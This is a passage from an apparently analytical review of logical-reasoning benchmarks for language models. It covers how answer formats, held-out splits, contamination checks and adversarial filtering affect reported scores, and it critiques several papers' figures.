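E = (A − 1/k) − F × (k − 1)/k

where A is accuracy with options and F is accuracy without them. Suppose a model gets 90% of four-option questions right, and 60% without the options. Then E = 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20. With a 60% success rate and random guesses for the rest, the model would have scored 70%, so the options gave it 20 points more than guessing would.

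Some of this gain may come from the grading. The program that checked free-text answers marked a number wrong if it had extra incorrect digits, a mistake a model can't make when it sees the options. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) avoids much of this problem by accepting answers within 20% of the correct value. It compares chance-corrected multiple-choice accuracy with the accuracy of programs that the models wrote to calculate the answer, and finds that multiple choice still inflated the scores.

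Raman and colleagues recommend having a model reason first and showing it the options only when it has to choose. This works for a calculation, but not for a question such as "Which of the following would most help to resolve the discrepancy?", which has no definite answer without the options. They removed such questions from their data, and the same filter would remove a large share of LogiQA and ReClor.

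The answer format can reverse the ranking of two methods. *LogiDynamics* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on analogy problems and two other tasks, each as multiple choice and as free text. The models either answered directly or first stated the pattern they saw and then applied it.

| Task | Multiple choice, direct | Multiple choice, pattern first | Free text, direct | Free text, pattern first |
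|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word analogies | 55.7% | 59.1% | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| Matrices of symbols | 28.6% | 37.7% | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| Functions on lists of numbers | 45.0% | 52.9% | 43.9% | 40.9% |
| Translation into an invented language | 41.4% | 50.5% | 29.7% | 27.1% |

Stating the pattern first helped on all four tasks in multiple choice but hurt on three of them in free text. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models can often find the right rule but make mistakes applying it. A slightly wrong result may still be close enough to identify the right option in multiple choice, but it is marked wrong in free text. The steep fall on word analogies may have another cause, since several words can often complete an analogy and the answer key may not list them all.

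### Judging, translating and finding counterexamples

A model can also judge that an argument is invalid without being able to show why. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, test three skills separately:

- **Validity.** The model reads some premises and six possible conclusions, and selects all the conclusions that must be true. The selection has to match the key exactly.
- **Translation.** The model turns an English sentence into a logical formula. Any equivalent formula counts.
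- **Countermodels.** The model gets an invalid argument in symbols and describes a small imaginary world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Any world that works counts.

The argument "Every vumpus is a zumpus; Sam is a zumpus; so Sam is a vumpus" is invalid. One countermodel has two individuals, 0 and 1. Both are zumpuses, only 0 is a vumpus, and Sam is 1. The real items are harder, with three to five premises and a world of three individuals.

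The benchmark has 1,500 items, and a solver checks the answers. The table shows accuracy on the English validity and translation items and on the countermodel items, which use only symbols.

| Model | Validity | Translation | Countermodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 72% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 76% | 42% |
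| DeepSeek-Chat | 76% | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 97% | 85% | 89% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 99% | 94% | 99% |

Conventional models did far worse on countermodels than on validity, while the two reasoning models did well on everything. The evidence on translation is weaker because DeepSeek-Chat translated better than it judged validity, and because the translation prompt told models to write only the formula. This kept conventional models from reasoning before they answered, but reasoning models could still do so.

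Rabern and colleagues also found that training a model on translation and countermodels did not help it judge validity. After they fine-tuned a small Llama model on 100,000 items of each kind, its translation score rose from 8.3% to 95.7% and its countermodel score from 0% to 22.7%, but its validity score fell from 36.7% to 21.3%. Most of that fall came from the format of its answers. The model had learned to write formulas and derivations, and it gave a usable answer to only 61% of the validity items, down from 97%. Its usable answers were right about as often as before.

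### How LogiHard rewrites a question

LogiHard, the framework that Liu, Weng and colleagues describe, changes the format of an exam question but keeps its content. Suppose the premises are "Every vumpus is a zumpus" and "Sam is a vumpus", and the question is which option must be true. The program rewrites the question as follows:

1. It moves the four options into the context as statements: (I) every zumpus is a vumpus, (II) Sam is not a zumpus, (III) Sam is a zumpus, (IV) Sam is a wumpus.
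2. The key to the original question is III, so it marks III as true and the others as false.
3. It builds compound statements that are true under this marking, such as "III or IV".
4. It builds others that are false, such as "Not III".
5. It draws some from each group and shuffles them. The new key is the full set of true ones.

The result might look like this:

| New option | Working | Correct? |
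|---|---|---|
| A. I or II | false or false | no |
| B. Only III | III is true and the rest are false | yes |
| C. Not III | not true | no |
| D. III or IV | true or false | yes |
| E. Not I and not II | not false and not false | yes |
| F. None of the four | III is true | no |

The model has to answer B, D and E. Every statement in the easiest items is an "only" statement. The second level adds "or", the third adds "not", and the hardest adds pairs of "not".

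The new key is valid because the truth of a compound statement depends only on the truth of its parts. Since III is true, "III or X" is true for any statement X. If the original key was right and every other option was false, the new key is right too, and nobody has to judge the content again.

The second condition often fails. Statement IV does not follow from the premises, but Sam could still be a wumpus. "Not IV" is correct if it means "IV need not be true" and unsupported if it means "Sam is not a wumpus". The problem is worse in exam questions that ask for the *best* option. In one item that Liu and colleagues print, a scholar argues that smoking and drinking may not affect lifespan, because ethnic groups that avoid both die younger than groups that don't. According to the answer key, only statement II, that the abstaining groups also have a poor diet, challenges this argument. But statement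 III, that smoking and drinking are major causes of the two deadliest cancers, seems a fair challenge too.

The new key includes "Not III and not IV". Claude Opus 4.6 rejected that option because it classified III as a challenge to the scholar. Liu and colleagues count its answer as a failure, yet they also write that this classification was correct, which would make the key wrong. They checked all the transformed items with an automatic theorem prover, but this check can only confirm that the compound statements agree with the original key.

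### How much accuracy fell

Liu and colleagues ranked the 6,235 exam questions by difficulty, using the reasoning that a model wrote while solving them, and kept the hardest 2,000. They transformed the 539 that had exactly four options and one correct answer, and left the other 1,461 unchanged. They tested twelve models on hard questions from each group.

| Model | Ordinary items | Compound items | Points lost | Share of score lost |
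|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 31.7% | 25.8 | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 26.7% | 27.7 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.8% | 26.7% | 30.2 | 53% |
| GLM-5 | 69.7% | 38.3% | 31.4 | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.8% | 30.0% | 31.8 | 51% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 31.2% | 32.7 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 23.3% | 36.2 | 61% |
| o3 | 62.8% | 25.0% | 37.8 | 60% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 30.0% | 44.2 | 60% |
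| Qwen3.6-Plus | 51.7% | 5.0% | 46.7 | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 65.4% | 18.3% | 47.1 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.7% | 16.7% | 56.1 | 77% |

Liu and colleagues report that scores fell by 31% to 56%. These figures are percentage points, and the lower one is too high because three models lost less than 31 points. The actual range is 26 to 56 points, or 45% to 90% of the original score.

They also applied the method to 128 questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on many subjects. Accuracy fell 47 points, from 89.84% to 42.86%, which suggests the effect isn't specific to logic exams. But no whole number of correct answers out of 128 gives 42.86%, so the two scores must come from different numbers of questions.

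The table's two columns also come from different questions. The ordinary items are from the 1,461 that Liu and colleagues left unchanged, and the compound items are from the 539 they transformed. An adaptive procedure chose each model's questions based on its earlier answers. The losses therefore mix the effect of the format with differences between the questions. Most of the compound scores are exact multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests 60 items per model and a margin of error of about 12 points. That margin is too small to explain the losses but large enough to make much of the ranking unreliable.

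Thirty graduate-level volunteers answered the same 30 hard questions in both formats without a time limit, and their accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 79.5%. Seeing the questions twice may have helped them.

### Weak reasoning or strict grading?

Liu and colleagues conclude that models have a gap in combinatorial reasoning, meaning that they judge the separate statements correctly but can't reliably combine the results. An alternative explanation is that the compound items are graded more strictly, since a model has to select every correct option and no others.

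Strict grading accounts for some of the loss. The twelve models averaged 62.5% on the ordinary items and 25.2% on the compound ones. A compound item with six options has 63 possible selections, so guessing almost never works. Correcting for chance, and assuming four options for the ordinary items, gives about 50% and 24%, which reduces the loss from 37 points to 26. Errors also accumulate across options. A model that judged each of six options correctly 80% of the time, independently, would get the whole item right only 26% of the time, close to the 25.2% average. All-or-nothing scoring of linked sub-questions has the same effect.

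Models also struggle to select every correct answer when questions contain no compound statements. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,604 questions with at least two correct options, in areas such as law and biomedicine. The best model, o3, got 41.8% of the questions completely right, although 87.5% of the options it picked were correct. Most models picked too few options. Telling three of them how many options were correct raised their average from 33.0% to 54.0%. On a smaller scale, *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports that recent models did best on single-answer questions and worse when several answers could be right.

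In LogiHard, accuracy also fell from 31.2% on items with one correct option to 12.4% on items with two or more. In 58.3% of their responses to compound items, the models stopped after one or two correct options even though their reasoning had identified others. In one puzzle about which day each of five cars must stay off the road, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that "Only I", "Not IV" and "Not III" were all true, then answered with just the first. It seems to have been looking for the single best description, as it would in an ordinary exam.

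But strict grading can't be the whole explanation. On LogicSkills' validity items, o3 also had to match a set of answers exactly, and it scored 99%. Those items usually have one valid conclusion, so they show that o3 can reject five wrong options, but they rarely test whether a model keeps looking after finding the first valid one. The volunteers also had to select every correct option, and they lost only 4.5 points. A weakness specific to these models is therefore likely, though the evidence points more to stopping early than to an inability to combine statements. Liu and colleagues examined 408 failures and found an error in judging the original statements in only 21% of them, and a failure to turn those judgments into a complete answer in 90%, with some failures involving both.

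A better test would give models the same questions in both formats and score each option separately as well as the whole answer. It would also include a version that tells the model how many options are correct. If accuracy recovered in that version, as it partly did on SATA-Bench, the main problem would be deciding how many options to select, and a curator could fix much of it by changing the prompt.

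## What do leave-out test sets show about generalisation?

A good score on held-out items shows that a model can solve them without having seen whatever the benchmark's curators kept out of training. The curators may keep out only the test questions or a whole kind of inference, so two benchmarks that both report "generalization" can measure very different things.

| Held out | Example | What a good score shows |
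|---|---|---|
| Random items | an in-distribution test set | The model did more than memorize its training items. |
| Wording | new paraphrases of familiar facts | It doesn't depend on particular phrases. |
| Combinations of rules | familiar family rules, joined in a new way | It can put known rules together. |
| Depth | eight-step proofs after training on three-step ones | It can keep applying the rules for longer. |
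| Inference rules | proof by contradiction after training without it | It can make a kind of step that the training left out. |
| Whole datasets | LogiGLUE's left-out half | Its skill survives a change of source, subject or format. |
| Items by date | an exam held after the training data ends | It did not get the answers from memory. |

A random split rules out little more than memorization, because statistical features can be enough to pass it, as with BERT on SimpleLogic.

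*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) builds several stricter tests into one dataset. Crowd workers wrote 6,016 paraphrases of small sets of family facts. The curators reserved some paraphrases for testing, kept some combinations of rules out of the training stories, and made test stories with more facts than any training story. The long test stories also use the reserved paraphrases, so a fall in accuracy on them could come from the length or the wording. BERT and the other models that read the text generalised much worse than a network that received the family relations directly, which suggests that part of their difficulty was in reading the text.

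### Longer proofs and unfamiliar rules

*Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (2025) treats greater complexity as a separate kind of generalization. Its example is a theorem prover that is trained on proofs of 5 to 10 steps and is then given a theorem whose shortest proof is ten times as long.

The mix of lengths in the test also matters. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, the model trained on chains of one to four steps, and the longest test drew evenly from chains of one to eleven, so about 36% of its items were no longer than the training ones. A single average over such a test overstates how well the model generalises to longer chains, so a curator should report accuracy at each length.

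Models can also struggle with items shorter than those they trained on. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) tested T5 and GPT models on syllogisms. Models trained on all lengths handled the short chains almost perfectly, but those trained only on longer chains did badly on them, and worst on the very shortest.

The best-known early test of generalisation to new inference rules is PrOntoQA-OOD, which Saparov, Pang and colleagues built in 2023 as a successor to PrOntoQA. It added rules such as proof by cases and proof by contradiction to *modus ponens*, and the worked examples in the prompt were simpler than the proofs the models had to write. The models of the time could combine familiar rules in new ways, but they struggled with longer proofs and needed a worked example to produce a proof by cases or by contradiction.

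In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ProverQA, a synthetic dataset. The models had to write each step with the premises it used. A step was invalid if a solver found that those premises could all be true while the step's conclusion was false, and later steps could not build on an invalid one. The researchers report that answers also improved on part of FOLIO, where some proofs need rules for "all" and "some" that the ProverQA training didn't cover.

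This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it appears. The rules were missing only from the final stage of training, and the models had already read many sentences using "all" and "some" in earlier stages. The models also received the premises as formulas alongside the English, so they did not have to work out the logical form of FOLIO's sentences themselves.

### LogiT5 on LogiGLUE's left-out half

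LogiGLUE holds out whole datasets, which ought to be a stricter test than any of these. Luo and colleagues compared LogiT5, which was trained on the ten training datasets, with Flan-T5, the model it started from. The table gives the results on the full left-out sets. The first six datasets are the ones closely related to a training dataset.

| Left-out dataset | Flan-T5 | LogiT5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
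| AbductionRules (people) | 0.0% | 96.0% | +96.0 |
| CLUTRR (systematic) | 15.4% | 100% | +84.6 |
| RuleBERT-Union | 24.9% | 62.3% | +37.4 |
| Bird-Electricity | 41.1% | 65.3% | +24.2 |
| NatlLang | 56.0% | 70.2% | +14.2 |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 52.7% | 23.1% | −29.5 |
| **Average, related datasets** | 31.7% | 69.5% | +37.8 |
| PrOntoQA | 6.5% | 33.5% | +27.0 |
| bAbi (deductive) | 40.2% | 65.8% | +25.7 |
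| WaNLI | 49.9% | 62.2% | +12.3 |
| ReClor | 40.2% | 47.0% | +6.8 |
| BIG-bench (logical arguments) | 43.8% | 40.6% | −3.1 |
| WinoLogic | 68.5% | 61.4% | −7.1 |
| BIG-bench (logical deduction) | 46.3% | 30.9% | −15.4 |
| bAbi (inductive) | 59.4% | 13.1% | −46.3 |
| **Average, other datasets** | 44.3% | 44.3% | 0.0 |

LogiT5 gained about 16 points on average over all fourteen datasets. On the eight without a close relative in training, the average gain was almost zero, with four scores rising and four falling. The overall average therefore mostly reflects how many related datasets the curators included.

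Even LogiT5's large gains over Flan-T5 come partly from learning the answer format. Flan-T5 got none of the 4,864 AbductionRules items right, which suggests that it never wrote its answers in the expected form. It also scored well below 50%, worse than random guessing, on two true-or-false datasets, RuleBERT-Union and Bird-Electricity. It's impossible to tell from these scores how much logic LogiT5 learned along with the format.

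LogiT5's 100% on the left-out CLUTRR test is also suspicious because it scored lower, 96.5%, on the supposedly easier in-distribution test. The left-out set has exactly 10,100 items, the same number as the CLUTRR training set. Luo and colleagues may have used the training portion of the "systematic" version instead of its test portion, and the training portion might not contain the longer stories and new combinations of rules. It is unclear from their paper which portion they used.

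The two test sets related to ProofWriter are more informative. LogiT5 scored 98.9% on ProofWriter, 70.2% on NatlLang, where people apparently reworded the rules, and 65.3% on Bird-Electricity. The underlying logic is much the same, so changing the wording and subject lowered the score by around 30 points.

The training half includes LogiQA as multiple choice, and the left-out half includes LogiQA 2.0, which presents related content as natural language inference. LogiT5 did worse than Flan-T5 on LogiQA 2.0, though it had little skill to transfer, since it scored only 38.6% on LogiQA. The size of the loss is uncertain, although neither of its two scores on LogiQA 2.0 shows a gain. LogiT5 scored 45.2% on a random 20% sample, about 22 points higher than on the full set. Sampling error on some 650 items is about 4 points, so one of the two scores must be wrong, or Luo and colleagues scored the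 two runs differently.

bAbi's inductive items are where LogiT5 lost most. CLUTRR was the only inductive dataset in its training, and its answers are all family relationships, which may have been worse preparation than none.

The PrOntoQA row can't be used as evidence about new inference rules because it's unclear which dataset Luo and colleagues used. They call it PrOntoQA in their list of datasets and PrOntoQA-OOD in their full results, and they report the same scores for Flan-T5 and LogiT5 in both.

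### Why the split holds out nothing for GPT-4

LogiGLUE's leave-out datasets are held out only for models trained on its training half, and GPT-4 was not trained on that split. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, which could include any of the 24 datasets, from either half, because they are all public.

Luo and colleagues concede that large models may be recalling exam questions from their training. GPT-4 scored 76% on ReClor and 90% on LogiQA 2.0, far above LogiT5, but it is a much more capable model, so the gap alone doesn't show recall. GPT-4 also did well on LogiQA 2.0 questions without their passages, which is a stronger hint of recall.

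The same doubt applies, to a lesser extent, to Flan-T5. Google had already fine-tuned it on a large collection of public tasks, so it was not new to this kind of question. When the training data is unknown, a curator can check for contamination by testing the model on items created after it was trained, or by changing existing items and seeing whether the model still gets them right.

### From symbols to realistic tasks

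A researcher who controls the training can run a cleaner experiment: train a model on pure symbols and test it on everyday language. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, did this with one symbolic task for each type of reasoning:

- **Deduction.** Find truth values that satisfy a logical formula.
- **Induction.** Find the next number in a sequence such as 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110. The steps repeat (×2, −4, ×2, +3), so the answer is 106.
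- **Abduction.** Given some formulas and a goal, work backwards to the truth values that would make the goal true.

Cao and colleagues trained two student models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on worked solutions to these problems written by two larger teacher models. They tried four training methods, including adding new layers to the student, and four training sets, one for each problem type and one mixture. Across both teachers and both students, this produced 64 trained versions. They tested every version on five realistic tasks: detective stories, αNLI, FOLIO, explanations of what pronouns refer to, and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia.

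The reported gain of "up to 14.60" points comes from a single task, the pronoun explanations, where one version of Llama rose from 48.6% to 63.2%. The same version fell from 28.8% to 18.7% on the detective stories. On the average of all five tasks, the best version of Llama gained 3.8 points and the best version of Qwen gained 2.6. Each was the best of 32 versions, which makes a gain more likely. Only 30 of the 64 versions beat the model they started from.

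Improvement on the symbolic task was a poor guide to improvement elsewhere:

| Student and training | Own symbolic task, before and after | Realistic tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, abduction, all parameters retrained | 1.7% → 39.7% | 55.4% → 59.2% |
| Llama, deduction, new layers | 14.0% → 70.0% | 55.4% → 52.0% |
| Qwen, deduction, new "expert" blocks | 79.7% → 92.0% | 68.4% → 71.0% |
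| Qwen, abduction, new layers | 35.3% → 35.7% | 68.4% → 55.3% |

The version of Llama that gained 56 points on formulas got slightly worse at the realistic tasks.

Cao and colleagues conclude that deduction transfers best, then induction, then abduction. This holds for Qwen, but the best deductive version led the best inductive one by less than half a point. It doesn't hold for Llama, whose best average came from abductive training. Training on the same type of reasoning as the test also wasn't always best. On αNLI, which is abductive, both students did better after inductive than abductive training. Poor transfer between types, as in UniADILR, may therefore depend a lot on the particular tasks.

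It is also unclear whether the students were learning logic. Cao and colleagues removed very short solutions but did not check whether the rest were correct. The Llama teacher solved only 33% of the deductive problems and 16% of the abductive ones, so many of the solutions its students learned from must have been wrong. If the students still improved, some of the gain may come from learning to work through problems at length. Training another student on equally long solutions to problems unrelated to logic would be a useful control.

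Gains from training on synthetic deduction seem modest elsewhere too. *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL* (2025) reports small improvements on ZebraLogic and PrOntoQA after such training, and some improvement on a mathematics competition.

### Holding out by date

A model can't have memorized a question written after its training data ended. Liu and colleagues added LogiQA22, a set of 2022 exam questions, to GLoRE for this reason. LogiQA 2.0 contains older questions from the same source.

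| Model | LogiQA 2.0 | LogiQA22 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 48.8% | 33.2% | −15.5 |
| GPT-4 | 72.3% | 58.5% | −13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.2% | 71.6% | −4.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 86.3% | +0.6 |

GPT-4's 14-point drop looks like a sign of contamination, and Liu and colleagues say it suggests limited exposure to the newer questions. They also attribute it to sensitivity to the "data distribution", meaning that the newer questions differ from the older ones in ways that affect the model's performance.

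RoBERTa's result supports the second explanation. RoBERTa was released in 2019, before LogiQA existed, so its pretraining data can't have included the test questions. It was then fine-tuned on other LogiQA questions, yet its accuracy still fell more than GPT-4's. The newer questions must therefore be harder or less like the older ones. The two models' results aren't quite comparable, though, because fine-tuning had adapted RoBERTa to the older questions, and Liu and colleagues didn't fine-tune GPT-4.

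LogiQA22 was no longer held out for QwQ-32B, whose training data runs to November 2024, two years after these exams. Its result therefore doesn't show that the newer questions are no harder. QwQ-32B may have reasoned better than GPT-4, or it may have seen both sets of questions. A test chosen by date is held out only for models older than the test, and the reasoning models came after LogiQA22. Testing the same group of people on both sets would have helped show whether the newer exam was harder for everyone.

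Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, ran a better comparison by testing eight models on both recent and older LSAT questions. The Law School Admission Council publishes one past LSAT a year, and Ku took the 77 recent questions from the April 2025 test. According to their developers, all eight models' training data ended before then. The 1,037 older questions came from ten earlier tests, which the models could have seen in training.

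| Model | April 2025 test | Older tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 98.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 55.8% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 53.2% | 63.2% |

If the models had been recalling answers, they should have done noticeably better on the older tests. None of the six larger models did. The last model had a 10-point gap, but its score on the new test ranged from 53% to 70% depending on the prompt, so Ku reasonably treats the gap as noise.

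The larger models' scores hardly depended on how Ku presented the questions. Ku tried a bare question, a long prompt that told the model it was an expert LSAT teacher, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. On the older tests, which have enough questions to detect small effects, the choice of prompt changed the score of each of the six larger models by at most 0.8 points. Shuffling the options changed their scores by at most 0.3 points.

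The training cutoff dates are not fully reliable, because developers report them and they usually cover only the main body of training data. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking came out months after the exam, so their developers could have added newer material in fine-tuning. QwQ-32B avoids this doubt because Alibaba released it in March 2025, before the exam. It scored about the same on the new test as on the old ones, though lower than the other models on both.

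Ku's experiment with reasoning switched off is another check for memorisation. Recalling an answer doesn't require working it out, so memorisation should be easiest to see when a model can't reason at length. Without reasoning, GPT-5 scored 93.5% on the new test and 95.5% on the older ones, and Claude Opus 4 scored 90.9% and 95.4%. Both did a little better on the older questions, as they would if they had memorised some of them. But the new test has only 77 questions, so gaps of 2 and 4.5 points amount to between one and four questions, which could easily be chance.

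These scores are good evidence that the models weren't reciting answers, but they don't show that the models can generalise to a new kind of problem. The LSAT's style changes little from year to year, and the models have probably read many explanations of old questions. The sample is also small. A model that would miss nearly 4% of such questions in the long run still has about a 5% chance of getting all 77 right. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 98.7% and 96.1% with the other two prompts.

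### Memorizing and learning at the same time

The other way to detect contamination is to alter the items. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. Ben can't be a knight, because then Ann would be one too and her statement would be false. So Ben is the knave and Ann is the knight. Now change Ben's statement to "At least one of us is a knave." Ben becomes the knight and Ann the knave. The puzzle looks almost the same and is no harder, but the memorized answer is now wrong.

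Their memorization score is

(puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 40 of those 90 after they are altered, its score is (90 − 40)/100 = 0.5. A low score can mean that the model reasons well or that it solves almost nothing, so the score has to be read alongside accuracy. A model that reasons unreliably will also fail some altered puzzles without having memorized anything. Xie and colleagues therefore compared scores on training puzzles and new puzzles, and found that they were generally higher on the training puzzles.

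Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles for each number of people, from two to eight. After fine-tuning, both models could solve nearly all of the easier training puzzles, but the memorization score on the eight-person puzzles was around 0.5. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the models solved almost none. That failure probably has more to do with what the word "knight" suggests than with memorizing particular puzzles.

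The models also learned to generalise. Training on puzzles with one number of people usually improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers, including larger ones. After GPT-4o mini was trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning, its accuracy on new eight-person puzzles rose from almost zero to 52%, and it reached about 90% on puzzles with four or five people. As training went on, the models memorised more puzzles, but of the puzzles they solved, they failed a smaller share when the puzzles were changed.

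Llama 3 8B improved when every training answer was wrong. Each wrong answer had the wrong label for at least one person but often had the right labels for others, and the model may have learned from the correct labels. GPT-4o mini did not improve when every answer was wrong, but it did when no more than half were.

A model that has memorized a benchmark's items may still be able to solve new ones, but its score on the memorized items is weak evidence of how well it would do. Testing it on the altered puzzles can show this, even if we don't know what the model trained on.

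## How do curators keep a benchmark hard as models improve?

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so high, or so alike, that it no longer shows which is better. ZebraLogic and SATBench had reached that point by 2026. To make a harder test, curators can keep only the items that models get wrong, or they can write harder items. Keeping only the missed items takes little work, because the items and their answers already exist. But when an answer key is wrong, correct answers are marked as mistakes, so the harder test ends up with a larger share of faulty items.

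### Filtering αNLI with BERT

Crowd workers had written several plausible and implausible middle sentences for each αNLI story, so Bhagavatula and colleagues could choose which pair to use in the test. They chose by *adversarial filtering*:

1. Start with one plausible and one implausible sentence for each story.
2. Split the stories at random and train BERT on one part.
3. Test BERT on the other part. Where it prefers the implausible sentence, leave the pair alone. Where it prefers the plausible one, usually swap in another pair for the same story that BERT finds harder to tell apart.
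4. Repeat this 50 times, making fewer swaps in the later rounds.

They also tried the method with OpenAI's first GPT model as the filter. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model tested | No filtering | Filtered with GPT | Filtered with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 80% | 52.6% | 63.1% |
| BERT | 88% | 72.0% | 68.6% |

Filtering made the test harder for both models, especially the model used as the filter. BERT's lead over GPT was 8 points without filtering, 19 points with GPT as the filter and 5.5 points with BERT as the filter. The published test was filtered with BERT, so comparing the two models on it would underestimate BERT's advantage.

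### Writing items to fool a model

Curators can also have people write new items that a particular model gets wrong. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) made the ANLI dataset this way in *Adversarial NLI*. A crowd worker received a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a statement that had that relation to the passage. The worker then saw the model's prediction and could try again, up to ten times in the later rounds, until the model mislabeled a statement. Other workers checked each successful attempt, and only the items they confirmed could go into the test set.

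There were three rounds, each against a stronger model. The error rates are percentages of all the statements that the workers wrote.

| Round | Model to fool | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, also trained on round 2 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% |

ANLI's checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent model errors. In the other half, the writer may have chosen the wrong label, or the statement may have been ambiguous. Without the checkers, the test set would have contained many such items.

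Even after the checking, the target model was still at a disadvantage. On the round 1 test, which targeted BERT, RoBERTa beat BERT by 68.7% to 44.2%. On the round 2 test, which targeted RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 19.3%, well below the 33% expected from guessing, while BERT, trained on nearly the same data, scored 32.6%. Nie and colleagues used several copies of RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3 and picked one at random for each attempt, so the workers had probably found weaknesses of RoBERTa in general rather than of one copy.

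### Why a filter collects faulty items

Suppose a share *e* of the items have a faulty key, and the filter model answers a share *a* of the sound items correctly. If it misses a faulty item with probability *m*, the share of faulty items among those it fails is

e × m / (e × m + (1 − e) × (1 − a))

Take 1,000 items, of which 50 are faulty, and a model that misses 45 of those 50.

| Model's accuracy on sound items | Sound items it fails | Faulty items it fails | Faulty share of the filtered set |
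|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 380 | 45 | 11% |
| 80% | 190 | 45 | 19% |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 98% | 19 | 45 | 70% |

When curators keep only the items a model gets wrong, a better model leaves them with a higher share of faulty answer keys. A dataset with 5% faulty keys is usable, but the items in it that a near-perfect model gets wrong are mostly faulty. The share of ANLI items that were confirmed fell after round 1, which fits this pattern.

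In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four datasets with each of 18 models in turn. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking changed depending on which model did the filtering, and almost every model dropped several places on data it had filtered itself.

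Five crowd workers had labeled each MNLI item, so Phang and colleagues could also check how much people agreed. The stronger the filter model, the less the workers agreed on the remaining items. Phang and colleagues note that these items could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. They suggest filtering with a varied group of models, which might spread the penalty more fairly but would still favor items that people disagree about.

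Filtering can also narrow what a test covers. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that filtering can remove every item that tests a skill the filter model has already mastered, even if the task depends on that skill.

The same problem seems to affect Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions whose organizers accepted only questions that leading models of the time failed. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 of its physics questions found 16 with wrong or physically impossible answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which presents a corrected version of the exam, cites an estimate that about 30% of the original's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

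Mislabeled items can change which model looks best. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined such items in ten standard test sets. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones on these items under the original labels but lower under the corrected labels.

### LogiEval-Hard

Liu and colleagues filtered LogiEval with a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They gave it three attempts at each question and kept the questions it got wrong most of the time. The resulting subset, LogiEval-Hard, has 1,617 of the 6,235 questions.

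The paper reports that all models did badly on the hard subset, with an average accuracy of 37.97%, but the table with this figure covers only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. That model scored 80.8% on the full benchmark. On the hard subset, it scored 65.4% on argument analysis, 28.0% on textual entailment and 16.0% on syllogisms.

The textual entailment score is suspiciously low. Most of these questions probably have three options, so guessing would give about 33%, and with 982 questions the shortfall is too large to be chance. To score below guessing, a model has to favor particular wrong options, either because it makes the same mistakes as the Qwen model or because some answer keys are wrong.

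Liu and colleagues also write that Gemini failed 82.3% of the questions the small model failed, but Gemini's score of 37.97% on those questions implies 62%. They may have meant that the small model failed 82.3% of the questions Gemini failed. Gemini made about 1,200 mistakes on the whole benchmark, and about 1,000 of them, or 84%, would be on the hard questions. The estimate is rough because some of Gemini's scores on the two sets are inconsistent.

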